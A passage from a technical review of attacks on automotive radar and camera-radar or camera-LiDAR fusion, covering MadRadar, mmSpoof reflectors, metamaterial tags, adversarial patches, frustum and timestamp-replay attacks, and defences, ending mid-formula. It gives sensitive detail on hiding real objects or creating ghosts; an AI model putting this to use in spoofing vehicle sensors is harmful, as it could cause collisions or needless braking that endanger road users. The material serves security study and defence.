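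In Ordean and Garcia's test, added noise hid every real object from the cell-averaging detector. A second type of detector uses the value of one high-ranking neighbouring cell instead of the average, so a few very strong cells affect it less. It still found one object, a metal corner built to return a strong echo. A pedestrian reflects far less, so the second detector protects pedestrians less well than road users that return stronger echoes.

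### MadRadar: attacking an unknown radar

Apart from the reflecting devices described below, the attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the radar's settings in advance. MadRadar, a black-box system built by Hunt and colleagues, instead works out the settings by listening to the radar's transmissions, and then attacks. The attacker still has to know where the radar is and how fast it is moving.

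The system waits for a rise in received power, which marks the start of a frame. It then records the signal and calculates how its frequency changes over time. Each chirp appears in this record as a sloping line. The software groups the points in each line and fits a straight line to them to estimate the chirp's slope and starting time. Averaging over many chirps makes the estimates more precise.

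Predicting when the next frame will start is harder, because each frame supplies only one starting time but up to 256 chirps. MadRadar therefore builds a copy of the chirp from its estimates and slides it along the recording to find where the two match best. It can attack after six frames, or about 0.2 seconds at the 33 frames per second used in the simulations.

Hunt and colleagues tested the estimates on 200 simulated radars with different settings. The average error was 0.14 nanoseconds for the time between chirps and 0.025% for the slope. In 95% of cases, the system predicted the start of the next frame accurately enough to keep the distance error below 2 metres.

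Once it has the estimates, MadRadar can mount an appearing attack by sending chirps with the delay and phase of the desired ghost. For a hiding attack, it creates a false echo at the real object's distance and speed, then blurs it over the neighbouring cells. This raises the detection threshold around the object, as in the numerical example above, but leaves most of the map unchanged, so ordinary noise monitoring is less likely to detect the attack than the broad noise that Ordean and Garcia used. A shifting attack hides the real object and adds a ghost elsewhere at the same time.

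The simulated appearing attack succeeded in more than 90% of 500 attacked frames, while the paper's conclusion gives a success rate of over 95% for its attacks in general. The errors below come from the successful frames in the two simulations and from 100 trials of 15 frames each with a physical prototype.

| | Simulated long-range radar | Simulated short-range radar | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
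| Smallest separation the radar can resolve | 0.21 m | 0.05 m | 6.1 m |
| Average error in distance | 1.49 m | 4.29 m | 7.53 m |
| 90% of distance errors are below | 1.28 m | 1.09 m | 9.67 m |
| Average error in speed | 0.15 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.42 m/s |
| 90% of speed errors are below | 0.04 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 1.80 m/s |

For the short-range radar, fewer than 5% of trials had very large distance errors, but these raised the average error to almost four times the level that 90% of frames stayed within. Such errors would do little to protect the car, because a tracker could discard the stray readings and keep the accurate ones.

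Hunt and colleagues tested the hiding attack in 400 simulations for each of four radar settings, with the attacker 75 metres away. Detection fell steeply for objects beyond about 25 metres, the distance at which an object's echo was about as strong as the attacker's signal. Nearer objects returned echoes strong enough to be detected. A hiding attack of this power would therefore hide a distant car but might fail shortly before a collision, when emergency braking still helps.

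The MadRadar prototype ran at 1.5 GHz because affordable programmable radios do not reach 77 GHz. Its timing was accurate to about 40 nanoseconds, or 6 metres, which explains most of its larger distance errors. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, credits MadRadar with high precision, but that fits the simulations better than the hardware. A 10-metre error matters little for a ghost 100 metres away, but it can put a ghost meant for the car's own path on the far side of a junction.

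The team also tested the prototype on a road. In the first test, the attacker and the radar were stationary, 15 metres apart, while a real car drove away at about 9 metres per second. The car was 50 metres away when the hiding attack began, and it disappeared from the radar's output immediately. In the second test, the attack made the departing car seem to turn round and approach. In the third, both devices were in moving vehicles, the attacker's travelling at 13 metres per second and the radar's at 4.5. The radar lost the attacker's car, which was pulling away, and reported one coming towards it instead. Each test was a single demonstration, so the results don't provide a success rate. The team processed the radar's recordings afterwards and did not connect its output to a car's brakes.

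### Sending back the radar's own signal

A device that alters and reflects the radar's own signal doesn't have to predict that signal. In *mmSpoof* (2023), Vennam, Jain and colleagues built an electronic reflector that receives each chirp, shifts its frequency, amplifies it and sends it straight back.

The frequency shift replaces the delay because it changes the beat frequency directly. At a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, each megahertz corresponds to 5 metres. Raising the returned signal by 2 MHz therefore makes the reflector appear 10 metres nearer, and lowering it by the same amount makes it appear 10 metres farther away, so the attacker can create a nearer ghost without sending anything early.

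A frequency shift also changes the phase from chirp to chirp, which alters the measured speed. Vennam and colleagues controlled distance and speed separately by using the fact that phase repeats after a full turn. With chirps 40 microseconds apart, changing the shift by 25 kHz takes the false speed through its whole range but moves the ghost by only 12.5 centimetres. An attacker can therefore set the distance with a coarse adjustment of the shift and the speed with a fine one.

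The reflector must still estimate the chirp's slope and timing from the received signal to calculate the right shift. It also adjusts its amplification so that the ghost's strength fits its distance. In outdoor tests against a commercial 24 GHz radar on a vehicle, the attack worked at up to 100 metres, including while the vehicles were moving. Sun and colleagues reached only 26 metres, though the two teams used different radars and antennas.

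Passive objects need no electronics, but they lack a transmitter's power advantage because their signal is an ordinary echo, which fades with the fourth power of distance. Shape can partly make up for this. A flat metal plate of area A facing the radar has a radar cross-section of 4πA²/λ², so at a wavelength λ of 4 millimetres, a plate 10 centimetres square has a cross-section of 79 square metres. If the plate turns by about one degree, almost all of the reflection misses the radar. Small objects can therefore considerably change what a radar detects, but the effect may depend on a narrow range of angles.

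*MetaWave* (2023) uses tags made of metamaterials, whose fine structure changes how they reflect radio waves. An attacker can stick them to an object to hide it or to create a ghost. The tags cost little and send no signal of their own, so a search for foreign transmitters will not find them. Hunt and colleagues point out that the attacker can't move the ghost during an attack and has to design each tag for a particular radar and setting. A later paper, *mmVanish*, extends the hiding attack to several radars.

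*TileMask* (2023) used shaped reflective objects on a vehicle to hide it from neural networks that detect objects in radar data. The radar measured actual reflections, which avoids the doubt about changes computed on stored radar points. The attacker must be able to attach the objects to the vehicle they want to hide, so the attack suits someone who wants to endanger the surroundings of their own parked car more than someone targeting a stranger in traffic.

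Programmable surfaces combine the two approaches. They have many small elements whose reflection of radio waves can be controlled electronically. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, recorded how a real event, such as a person walking, disturbs the radio signals in a room. They then used a programmable surface to reproduce the whole disturbance, without knowing which features the sensing system would examine. In one setting, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings recognised the intended activity in 58% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

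The experiments used Wi-Fi and other indoor signals, and vehicles appear only as a possible future application. The attacker needs access to the room, a fixed transmitter and receiver, and a model of how the surface affects the signal between them. A car at 50 km/h travels one 77 GHz wavelength in 0.3 milliseconds, so the model would quickly become wrong. The result matters for car radar mainly as an argument that analysing the received signal alone cannot reveal an attack that reproduces a complete and consistent echo.

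### Radar-only defences

Comparing measured speed with the change in distance takes almost no extra work, because the radar already measures both speed and distance. This check stops attacks that falsify only distance, such as the first cable experiments, but not Komissarov and Wool's attack, MadRadar or mmSpoof, which all make the speed match the change in distance.

Randomised chirps are harder to evade. The radar changes some property of its signal unpredictably and checks whether the echoes changed in the same way. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of this defence, which they call challenge and response. In the first, the radar gave each chirp a random phase. The radar can subtract these phases from real echoes, but a false signal without them no longer adds up to a clear peak, and the ghost smeared across many speeds. In the second, the radar varied the starting frequency of its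 chirps, and the attack had no meaningful effect.

Randomising the phase protects better against ghosts than against hiding attacks, because the smeared signal can still hide a real object. Over a frame of 256 chirps, random phases make the false signal's peak about 256 times weaker relative to a real echo. But an attacker 50 metres away, transmitting at the radar's own power, starts with a signal about 3,100 times as strong as the echo of a real object at that distance. The smear would therefore still be about 12 times as strong as the echo.

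Hunt and colleagues also tested MadRadar against a radar that shifted the start of each frame by a random amount, typically around 1 microsecond. A shift of 1 microsecond moves a ghost by 150 metres, so ghosts no longer appeared where the attacker wanted them. The team then programmed MadRadar to detect the randomisation and spread its hiding signal over about 1,000 metres of range and 200 metres per second of velocity. The radar again failed to detect the real car. Such a broad signal is close to jamming, so a radar might at least detect that something is wrong, and the car could then warn the driver and slow down.

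Randomising the radar's phase and start time does little against a device that reflects the radar's own signal, because the reflection has the same phase and timing as a genuine echo. Pausing transmission to listen for foreign signals doesn't help much either, since the reflector has no signal to reflect during the pause. Changing the slope from chirp to chirp is more promising. A fixed shift of 2 MHz moves a ghost by 10 metres at a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond and by 7.5 metres at 40, so the ghost's apparent distance would change within a single frame. The presentation slides for *mmSpoof* list changes to every chirp as a countermeasure, along with high-resolution radar and multiple sensors.

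Such changes can interfere with the radar's own measurements, because its software normally finds speeds by comparing identical chirps, and the chirps' slope and duration determine how finely it measures distance. Ordean and Garcia consider the starting frequency the only practical property to randomise, and they expect randomising it to make their own attack impossible. Komissarov and Wool warn that random phases require extra circuitry and add errors. According to Hunt and colleagues, in 2023 no commercial radar of this type could randomise its chirps and frames this way.

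| Defence | Attacks it stops | Attacks that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Compare speed with change in distance | False distance alone | False distance and speed that agree |
| Random phase | Ghosts made from copied or predicted chirps | Strong hiding signals; reflecting devices |
| Random frame times | Ghosts placed by prediction | Broad hiding signals; reflecting devices |
| Random slope for each chirp | Predicted chirps; reflectors with a fixed frequency shift | Broad noise; tags that weaken a real echo |
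| Pauses in transmission | Transmitters that keep sending | Reflecting devices |

Another approach is to look for traces of the attacker's hardware. Sun and colleagues trained a program on 3,000 normal signals to recognise the statistical properties of a car's own radar, then tested it on 3,000 signals recorded under attack. They report 98.9% accuracy, but the test set contained no normal signals, so this figure does not measure false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged even 1% of normal frames, a radar taking 33 frames a second would raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

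Signal strength could also help reveal an attack. Komissarov and Wool's transmitter uses the first two chirps of a frame to synchronise, so the radar receives two weak echoes followed by many strong ones. Software could search for this pattern, although weather and changing reflections also alter an echo's strength. A system that predicts the whole frame, as MadRadar does, would not produce this pattern.

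Newer 4D radars may make directions harder to fake because they have more antennas and also measure height, as Khan and colleagues note in *SoK*. If a transmitter is 20 metres away and 2 metres higher than the radar, a ghost at 60 metres appears along the same line, 6 metres above the radar, where the software might take it for a bridge or an overhead sign. An attacker could avoid this by placing the transmitter at the radar's height. Finer angular resolution would also help a radar separate two transmitters that an older model merges into one ghost. The transmitter experiments described above falsified distance, speed and horizontal direction but not height, so they do not measure how much protection a 4D radar would add.

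### From the test bench to traffic

Each transmitter experiment simplifies road conditions differently. Komissarov and Wool used cables, MadRadar's prototype operated at a fiftieth of the usual frequency, and Ordean and Garcia's radars stood still 4 metres apart. Hunt and colleagues expect MadRadar's results to hold at 77 GHz with better hardware. That is plausible, since their simulations predicted the prototype's distance errors fairly well, but they underestimated its speed errors.

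Geometry limits a roadside attacker more than these tests suggest. Sun and colleagues' attack reached 26 metres and failed when the transmitter was more than about 10 degrees off the radar's axis. A transmitter 3 metres to the side of the car's path leaves this zone when the car is 17 metres away, so the attack can work over only about 9 metres of road. A car covers that distance in two seconds at the parking-lot speed of 16 km/h, but in 0.65 seconds at 50 km/h, and a black-box attacker would need part of that time to estimate the radar's settings. A stronger antenna would extend the reach. An attacker in the car ahead could remain in view for minutes, but would have to track the relative distance and speed continuously.

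Traffic also adds signals that a test site lacks. Other cars' radars could confuse an attacker's estimates, and echoes from lorries and barriers could produce extra copies of a ghost that reveal it as false. The same clutter might help the attacker by making false detections seem normal. Sun and colleagues tested in an open parking lot with little radar interference or clutter. They also mounted their radar on the roof, whereas a front radar normally sits low on the car, where vehicles ahead can block the signal from a roadside transmitter.

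These teams attacked development radars, programmable radios or a commercial radar they had fitted themselves, unlike the researchers who jammed a Tesla's own radar in 2016. A carmaker's software may require an object to persist over many frames, and may ignore stationary echoes that resemble roadside metal. Under the rules in Zhang, Luo and colleagues' *SoK*, an error can cause braking or a collision only if it appears close to the car. A ghost at 100 metres would have to approach convincingly for several seconds to meet that condition, and the longest controlled series in the MadRadar accuracy tests had 15 attacked frames.

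## Fused perception when one sensor is attacked

A ghost target on the radar may do no harm if the camera shows an empty road, and the radar may still detect a pedestrian whom a patch hides from the camera. How much the second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two sensors' outputs. Few researchers have measured this. *SoK*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, lists 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which had reported results against fused sensors.

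### When one report is enough and when both must agree

In late fusion, a rule determines which objects from the sensors' separate lists the software keeps. Suppose the camera misses an object 2% of the time and the radar misses it 10% of the time. Suppose also that these errors are independent, so a miss by one sensor doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. If the software keeps any object that at least one sensor reports, it loses the object only when both miss it:

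0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%

An attack that raises the camera's miss rate to 90% raises the combined rate to

0.90 × 0.10 = 9%

If the software requires both sensors to report the object, it misses the object whenever either sensor does. The combined miss rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8% without an attack and 1 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 91% with one. The radar therefore gives no protection against a hiding attack on the camera.

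The advantage reverses for appearing attacks. Suppose the camera reports a ghost in 1% of frames and the radar in 5%, and an attacker raises the radar's rate to 90%.

| | Either sensor is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects, no attack | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| Missed objects, camera attacked | 9% | 91% |
| Ghosts, no attack | 6% | 0.05% |
| Ghosts, radar attacked | 90% | 0.9% |

If a car's collision avoidance accepts any object that either the camera or the radar detects, it also accepts false detections from both, so the car will brake for more objects that don't exist.

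Assuming that the sensors' errors are independent can overstate how well fusion works on the road. A distant pedestrian fills few pixels and also returns a weak radar echo, so both sensors tend to miss the same person. If the radar misses such pedestrians 40% of the time, the combined miss rate under the camera attack is 36% instead of 9%, even when the system accepts a detection from either sensor. An attacker can choose an object that the radar already detects poorly, or use one that deceives several sensors at once.

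### Camera-radar models with altered data

Most recent camera-radar models combine features instead of lists, so they have no explicit rule of this kind. Zhou and colleagues measured how well five such models perform when one sensor's data are wrong. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each point in the image.

The team altered nuScenes camera images in eight ways. Three were ordinary blurs that imitate a dirty lens, four were motion blurs based on Poltergeist's acoustic attack, and the last was the distortion from LensAttack. In the radar data, the team gave points false distances, removed points or added ghost points. Each test altered only one sensor's data.

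The table below shows three of the camera disturbances at their strongest setting. Depth error is the average absolute error, presumably in metres. For RC-PDA, the table uses the lower of two reported series.

| Model | Measure | Unaltered images | Gaussian blur | Vertical motion blur | LensAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | mAP | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.270 |
| CRN | mAP | 0.473 | 0.353 | 0.354 | 0.366 |
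| RC-PDA | Depth error | 0.83 | 1.91 | 2.28 | 1.75 |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | 2.04 | 10.53 | 10.42 | 7.74 |
| DORN | Depth error | 2.38 | 4.68 | 10.33 | 4.20 |

Much of the damage occurs at moderate settings. The mildest vertical blur raised Cam&mmWave's error by 251%, to 7.16, and the middle setting raised it by about 391%, to 10.03, almost as high as the strongest setting did. Zhou and colleagues cite these increases as evidence that an attack need not be extreme, but Cam&mmWave was the most sensitive model. The same mild blur raised RC-PDA's error by 48%.

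The two detectors seem to hold up better, keeping about 75% of their original mAP. But RADIANT's score ends between 0.270 and 0.272 under seven of the eight disturbances, a suspiciously narrow range for such different kinds of damage. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, so the other five cameras may account for nearly all of the remaining score. If so, intact radar data helped detect few of the objects ahead of the car, and the average hides this. A separate score for objects in the front view would show whether this is true.

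The radar disturbances had much smaller effects, again at their strongest settings:

| Model | Measure | Unaltered radar | Distances wrong by 200% | 70% of points removed | 50% ghost points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | mAP | 0.380 | 0.365 | 0.370 | 0.372 |
| CRN | mAP | 0.575 | 0.530 | 0.559 | 0.537 |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | 2.04 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.07 |
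| DORN | Depth error | 2.26 | 2.64 | 2.31 | 2.29 |

CRN lost only 3% of its mAP when 70% of the radar points disappeared, compared with 25% under heavy camera blur. When radar distances were wrong by 200%, its average error in the position of detected objects rose only from 0.416 to 0.453.

### Why the radar changes did so little damage

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the models. Camera images cover the whole scene densely, while nuScenes radar supplies few points. The detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. They also give each remaining point a learned confidence weight. A ghost point on an empty stretch of road matches no proposal, so the detector discards it. The depth models use radar distances more directly, and Zhou and colleagues found them somewhat more sensitive to false radar data.

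This design matches radar points to objects that the camera proposes, which makes it resistant to radar ghosts but vulnerable to attacks that hide objects from the camera. If the camera proposes no object where there is a car, the software may discard the car's real radar echo. This resembles the rule in the late-fusion example that both sensors must agree.

Radar attacks could still harm fused systems. Zhou and colleagues did not compute any of their radar changes to harm a particular model, and computed changes may do more harm, as in Hadad and colleagues' attack on a radar-only network. Even with 70% of the radar points removed, one or two of those left may be enough to confirm a car that the camera already sees. The ghost points were also generic, whereas the better radio attacks produce a ghost that approaches over many frames with a consistent distance and speed.

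The camera changes were not tailored to the models either, but heavy blur removes most of the detail in an image. A fairer comparison would also remove the radar data completely. This would show how much the models gain from radar, which is the most benefit that an attack on the radar could take away.

The tables also have different baselines. CRN starts at an mAP of 0.473 in the camera tests and 0.575 in the radar tests, which suggests a different version of the model or a different set of scenes. Percentage changes within each table are safer to compare than raw scores. Even then, small differences mean little, since adding 10% ghost points raised CRN's mAP from 0.575 to 0.582. The models were much more sensitive to disturbed camera data than to disturbed radar data, a gap too large to explain this way, but the tests cover only these models and disturbances.

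### Camera patches against camera-LiDAR models

Research on cameras and LiDAR shows why generic disturbances are a poor guide to the effects of an optimised attack. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera, the sensor these models depend on less. Moving random LiDAR points did much more harm than replacing random pixels. A model trained on LiDAR alone also performed almost as well as the fused one. For BEVFusion-PKU, one of the six, the mAP was 0.649 with LiDAR alone, 0.227 with cameras alone and 0.679 with both.

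A computed patch could still do great damage. To find where to put it, Cheng and colleagues searched for a small change to the image that would suppress every detection:

minimise over p and M: average of s(x′, l)² + λ · average of M²

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

Here x is the camera image, l the unaltered LiDAR data, s the detector's confidence scores and p a replacement pattern. The mask M is 0 where the image keeps its original pixel and 1 where the pattern replaces it. The first term rewards lower confidence, the second penalises a large mask, and λ sets the balance between them. After the search, M is high where changing the image does most to suppress detection.

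In four models these areas lay mainly on vehicles and pedestrians. In the other two, BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT, they covered the whole scene, including the road. A patch on the road might therefore hide objects that it doesn't touch. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a recording from a car waiting at a traffic light. They used half of the recording to compute a patch of 2 by 2.5 metres, inserted it 7 metres ahead of the car and measured its effect on the other half. BEVFusion-PKU's mAP fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and BEVFusion-MIT's from 0.886 to 0.553. The other four models' scores changed by less than 2%.

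A one-metre patch on the back of a vehicle worked against all six. The average confidence for that vehicle fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the detection threshold of 0.3, although the LiDAR data still contained its shape. On a camera-only model, the confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so LiDAR weakened the attack slightly but did not prevent it.

A simplified calculation shows how false camera data can override correct LiDAR data in a network. Let a fused feature be

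c = w₁a + w₂b

where a comes from the camera, b from the LiDAR, and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. If the attack changes a by Δ, the fused feature changes by w₁Δ even though b is correct. A small w₁ reduces the change, but a computed pattern can compensate with a larger Δ. Random noise, which mostly cancels out, gives little warning of what an optimised pattern can do.

The BEVFusion-PKU results suggest that false data can also be worse than missing data. Training the model without cameras lowered its mAP by about 4%, while the road patch lowered it by 57%. These figures come from different scenes and separately trained models, so the exact ratio means little. Still, they suggest that radar attacks could harm a camera-radar model even if it performs well with most of its radar points missing.

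Cheng and colleagues also printed the road patch and photographed it at a real junction, with three people standing where pedestrians stood in a recorded scene. They put the photographs into 30 recorded frames but kept the original LiDAR data, so no LiDAR unit measured the people in the photographs. The average confidence for the three people fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

The road patch works only at close range. In tests, a larger version measuring 3 by 5 metres had a strong effect up to 9 metres but almost none at 10. A car at 50 km/h covers 9 metres in about 0.65 seconds, so the patch is better suited to attacking a car waiting at a crossing than one in moving traffic. The patch on a vehicle still worked at 15 metres when it was one metre square, but had almost no effect at that distance when it was half as wide. These were white-box attacks, so the results don't show how well they would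 transfer to a carmaker's software.

The researchers traced the road patch's effect to the part of the network that processes images. In the two vulnerable models, this part was a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image. The tested models that processed images with small local filters reacted mainly to changes on the objects. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a local-filter network for images, the sensitive areas moved closer to the objects. Developers may therefore be able to make road patches less effective without adding a sensor, but repeating the attack on the retrained model would be better evidence than mapping its sensitive areas.

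### False points in line with a real car

An attacker can also make false LiDAR data agree with a genuine camera image. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first simulated false objects in the LiDAR data where the camera showed nothing. Three of the four fusion models they compared generally accepted fewer than 5% of these objects. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

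The team then placed the false points directly in front of or behind a real car, as seen from the victim vehicle. Because a single camera image does not measure distance, the false points still line up with the camera's box. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that the box could represent. In one example, 20 false points made a model place a car about 7 metres too far away, even though 238 genuine points showed its real position.

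In simulation, some number and placement of points created a ghost for almost every target car at medium range. This is the best result over many attempts per car, so it is not a success rate for an attacker who gets one attempt. The physical experiments showed that a laser could put points in the right region, but the spoofer and the victim's LiDAR were both stationary.

In a system that combines cameras and radar, an electronic reflector on the car ahead, like the one in *mmSpoof*, makes the radar measure a false distance in the direction of a real car. Because the camera also detects a car in that direction, a check that compares only directions and labels would miss the attack. The software also has to check the distance.

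### Genuine data from the wrong moment

Even unaltered measurements can mislead a fused system if they come from different moments. Cameras and LiDAR take measurements at different times, so the software pairs each image with the LiDAR scan whose timestamp is closest. It accepts the pair if

|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

where t_C and t_L are the two timestamps and τ is the allowed difference. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, exploit this rule in an attack called DejaVu. The attacker makes an old scan carry a new timestamp, and the software combines it with a current image.

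DejaVu requires access to the car's internal network, for example through a diagnostic port, a flaw in an internet-connected component or tampering during manufacture. An attack with a patch or roadside transmitter needs far less access. Shahriar and colleagues implemented DejaVu on a small network of computers that replayed recorded sensor data, but did not test it on a real vehicle.

Delaying the LiDAR data by one frame, about a tenth of a second, cut the car-detection score of the model MVXNet from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100 on KITTI, a set of German road recordings. Delaying the camera data instead had almost no effect. The same LiDAR delay cut the score of a version of BEVFusion from 88.8 to 30.5, and delaying both sensors cut it to 9.6.

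Some of the lost score may come from cars that were still detected but reported slightly behind their true positions. If a test requires a box to overlap the true one by at least 70%, a 4-metre box that is 1 metre out of place fails, because the overlap is 3 metres out of a combined length of 5, or 60%. The danger depends on how far the box shifted and how fast the car was moving, and the score doesn't measure either.

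Tracking depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay lowered a standard measure of tracking accuracy by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames lowered it by only 1.4%, because the old image still matched the old scan, but random delays of up to five frames lowered it by 60.5%. The sensors can therefore agree even when their data are out of date. In simulations with Autoware, old LiDAR scans led to a collision with an oncoming lorry in one case and needless emergency braking in another.

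Checks on an object's surroundings or movement may miss this attack because the old scene was genuine and everything in it moved normally. The better defence is to protect the timestamps with cryptographic signatures, counters that can only increase and several independent clocks. Shahriar and colleagues also trained a detector on the usual similarity between camera and LiDAR features. On two data sets, it scored 0.97 and 0.99 against constant delays but only 0.92 and 0.88 against random delays, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

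### What consistency checks catch

A cross-sensor consistency check needs a quantity that both sensors measure. For distance, Zhou and colleagues suggest a normalised disagreement, which is approximately

e = |d_C − d_R| / (σ_C + σ_R)

where d_C and d_R are the camera's and radar's distance estimates and σ_C and σ_R their uncertainties. Take a camera uncertainty of 3 metres, a radar uncertainty of 0.5 metres and an alarm threshold of 3. If an attack makes a car at 15 metres appear to the camera at 50 metres, the disagreement is 35/3.5 = 10, and the software raises an alarm. If a lens makes a car at 20 metres appear at 25, the disagreement is only 5/3.5 ≈ 1.4.

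With these settings, an attacker can falsify the distance by up to 10.5 metres without causing an alarm. A lower threshold reduces this margin but also flags more ordinary measurement errors. The check is most useful where a small remaining error doesn't matter, but a car in slow traffic may be less than 10 metres from the vehicle ahead.

Other checks can compare where the camera and radar place objects on a map of the surroundings, or compare the speed measured by radar with movement in the camera images. These checks are suited to detecting attacks that shift an object's apparent position, hide a vehicle or make a false one appear, but they cannot detect a changed number on a sign.

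Some checks compare views from different cameras. *AD²* (2026) trains a network on three overlapping camera views from two successive moments to recognise disturbances that break the usual match between views or over time. This could reveal interference in one camera. But a printed poster need not cause a mismatch, because it looks the same to every camera that sees it and stays in place from frame to frame.

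The frustum attack exploits a similar gap in checks between camera and LiDAR by keeping the front view consistent. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) addresses this by comparing relationships between objects. One program turns the camera scene into a graph, with objects as points and relationships such as relative position as links, and another builds a graph from the LiDAR detections. In the published examples, an attacker moved a pedestrian and a van farther away in the LiDAR data. Their direction still matched the camera image, but comparing the graphs exposed the change because their relationships to other objects did not match. These individual cases do not show how often ordinary errors would cause alarms.

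Hallyburton and colleagues tested a defense that checks for the empty "shadow" a solid object should leave in LiDAR data. With the four fusion models, it missed 58% to 91% of frustum attacks and wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. Even with no attacker, a car that deleted every object this check rejected would be less safe than a car without the check.

Attackers can also try to pass a check that compares sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) simulated matching false evidence in camera and LiDAR data, which leaves no disagreement for the check to detect.

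### How much weight to give each sensor

A system that detects a disagreement between sensors still has to determine which one to trust. Cheng and colleagues leave this question open. Zhou and colleagues propose predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the vehicle's own movement, then checking which sensor departs from the prediction. If the radar still detects a car in its predicted position but the camera suddenly shows an empty road, the camera is more likely to be wrong.

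A gradual attack can also corrupt the tracker's prediction of an object's path. In one of Hallyburton and colleagues' simulations, a false object appeared to accelerate towards the car over two seconds. The tracker was set to reject detections that differed too much from the predicted path, but it accepted eight of the ten false ones. Each accepted detection moved the predicted path towards the attacker's next false detection.

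Instead of choosing one sensor, the software could continuously adjust their influence. For features in a common format, Zhou and colleagues write this reliability weighting as

F = w_C F_C + w_R F_R, with w_C + w_R = 1

F_C and F_R are the camera and radar features, and the weights depend on each sensor's estimated uncertainty and on how well the two sensors agree. The weights could vary across the image, so that a patch on one car would not reduce the camera's weight for the whole road. Zhou and colleagues propose this design but have not tested it.

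A common way to combine distance estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty, which works well only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate. If the radar reports a car at 15 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, and the attacked camera reports it at 50 metres with an uncertainty of 3 metres, the combined estimate is about 16 metres, an error that may be tolerable. But if the attack also makes the camera appear as certain as the radar, the estimate becomes 32.5 metres, where neither sensor reports a car. An attacker who knows the weighting method could compute a pattern that corrupts the camera's distance estimate while keeping its stated uncertainty low.

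An attacker could also exploit reliability weighting. Blurring the camera might make the software rely on radar, which the attacker could then spoof. Zhou and colleagues suggest training on damaged and missing data from each sensor, then testing with disturbances that did not appear in training. Tests should also include an attacker who targets the weighting.

One proposal is to switch to a separate perception path when a sensor becomes unusable, relying mainly on the other sensor. If a car loses its camera, radar could provide enough information to slow down behind traffic, but not to follow lane markings or traffic lights. A radar-based fallback is therefore better suited to stopping the car safely than to completing the journey.

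### Acting on a disagreement

Ordinary errors cause disagreements too. With the miss rates from the late-fusion example, exactly one of the two sensors misses an object in

0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6%

of cases without any attack. When the attack raises the camera's miss rate to 90%, they disagree in 82% of cases. A single disagreement is weak evidence, but eight in ten frames would be much stronger. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would happen by chance about once in a million sets of ten frames without an attack, and in about 74% of sets with one. Real errors often persist, because a pedestrian who is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next. An engineer would therefore need recorded driving data to set the limit.

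The car can act before it knows which sensor is wrong. Shahriar and colleagues recommend slowing down, leaving more space or reducing the level of automation when confidence is low. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared for one second lowers the speed by about 7 km/h and gives a camera time to record another 30 frames. If the sensors still disagree and the possible object is close, the car can brake harder.

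This response limits the harm from a hiding attack, but it lets an attacker who can only create ghost objects slow traffic repeatedly. Hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision, so the software needs stronger evidence for an emergency stop than for easing off the accelerator. When deciding whether to keep radar, carmakers also consider how often a second sensor causes needless braking.

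## Objects and signals that deceive several sensors at once

Slowing down when sensors disagree protects a car from an attack only if at least one sensor still measures correctly. An object that misleads every sensor in the same way causes no disagreement, so the error passes a cross-sensor consistency check.

### Why the miss rates no longer multiply

The late-fusion example multiplied a 2% miss rate for the camera by a 10% miss rate for the radar. The general rule is

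P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera misses)

The second factor equals the radar's ordinary miss rate only if the errors are independent, which they are not when both have the same cause. Let q be the share of objects that an attacker has altered to deceive both sensors. Then

P(both miss) = q · a_C · a_R + (1 − q) · m_C · m_R

where a_C and a_R are the miss rates for altered objects, and m_C and m_R those for ordinary ones. If an alteration raises both rates to 90% and affects one object in a hundred, the system misses 1.0% of all objects. An engineer who measured each sensor separately on the same traffic would find miss rates of 2.9% and 10.8%, multiply them and expect 0.3%.

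The danger to a chosen victim is also greater than the average indicates. Both sensors miss an altered object 81% of the time, compared with 9% when the attack affects only the camera. Under the rules in Zhang, Luo and colleagues' *SoK*, a sensor error gets through fusion only if it dominates the combined result. The error dominates easily when both sensors miss the object, because no correct report remains.

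### A printed object hidden from camera and LiDAR

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, set out to disprove the assumption that an attacker can't deceive all the sensors at once. They needed one physical change that both sensors would detect. Changing an object's shape moves the points that LiDAR measures and also alters the pixels in the camera image, whereas a sticker changes the object's colour, which barely affects LiDAR.

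They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and solved

minimise over S′: E[L(t(S′)) + λ · R(S′)], with no surface point moved by more than ε in any direction

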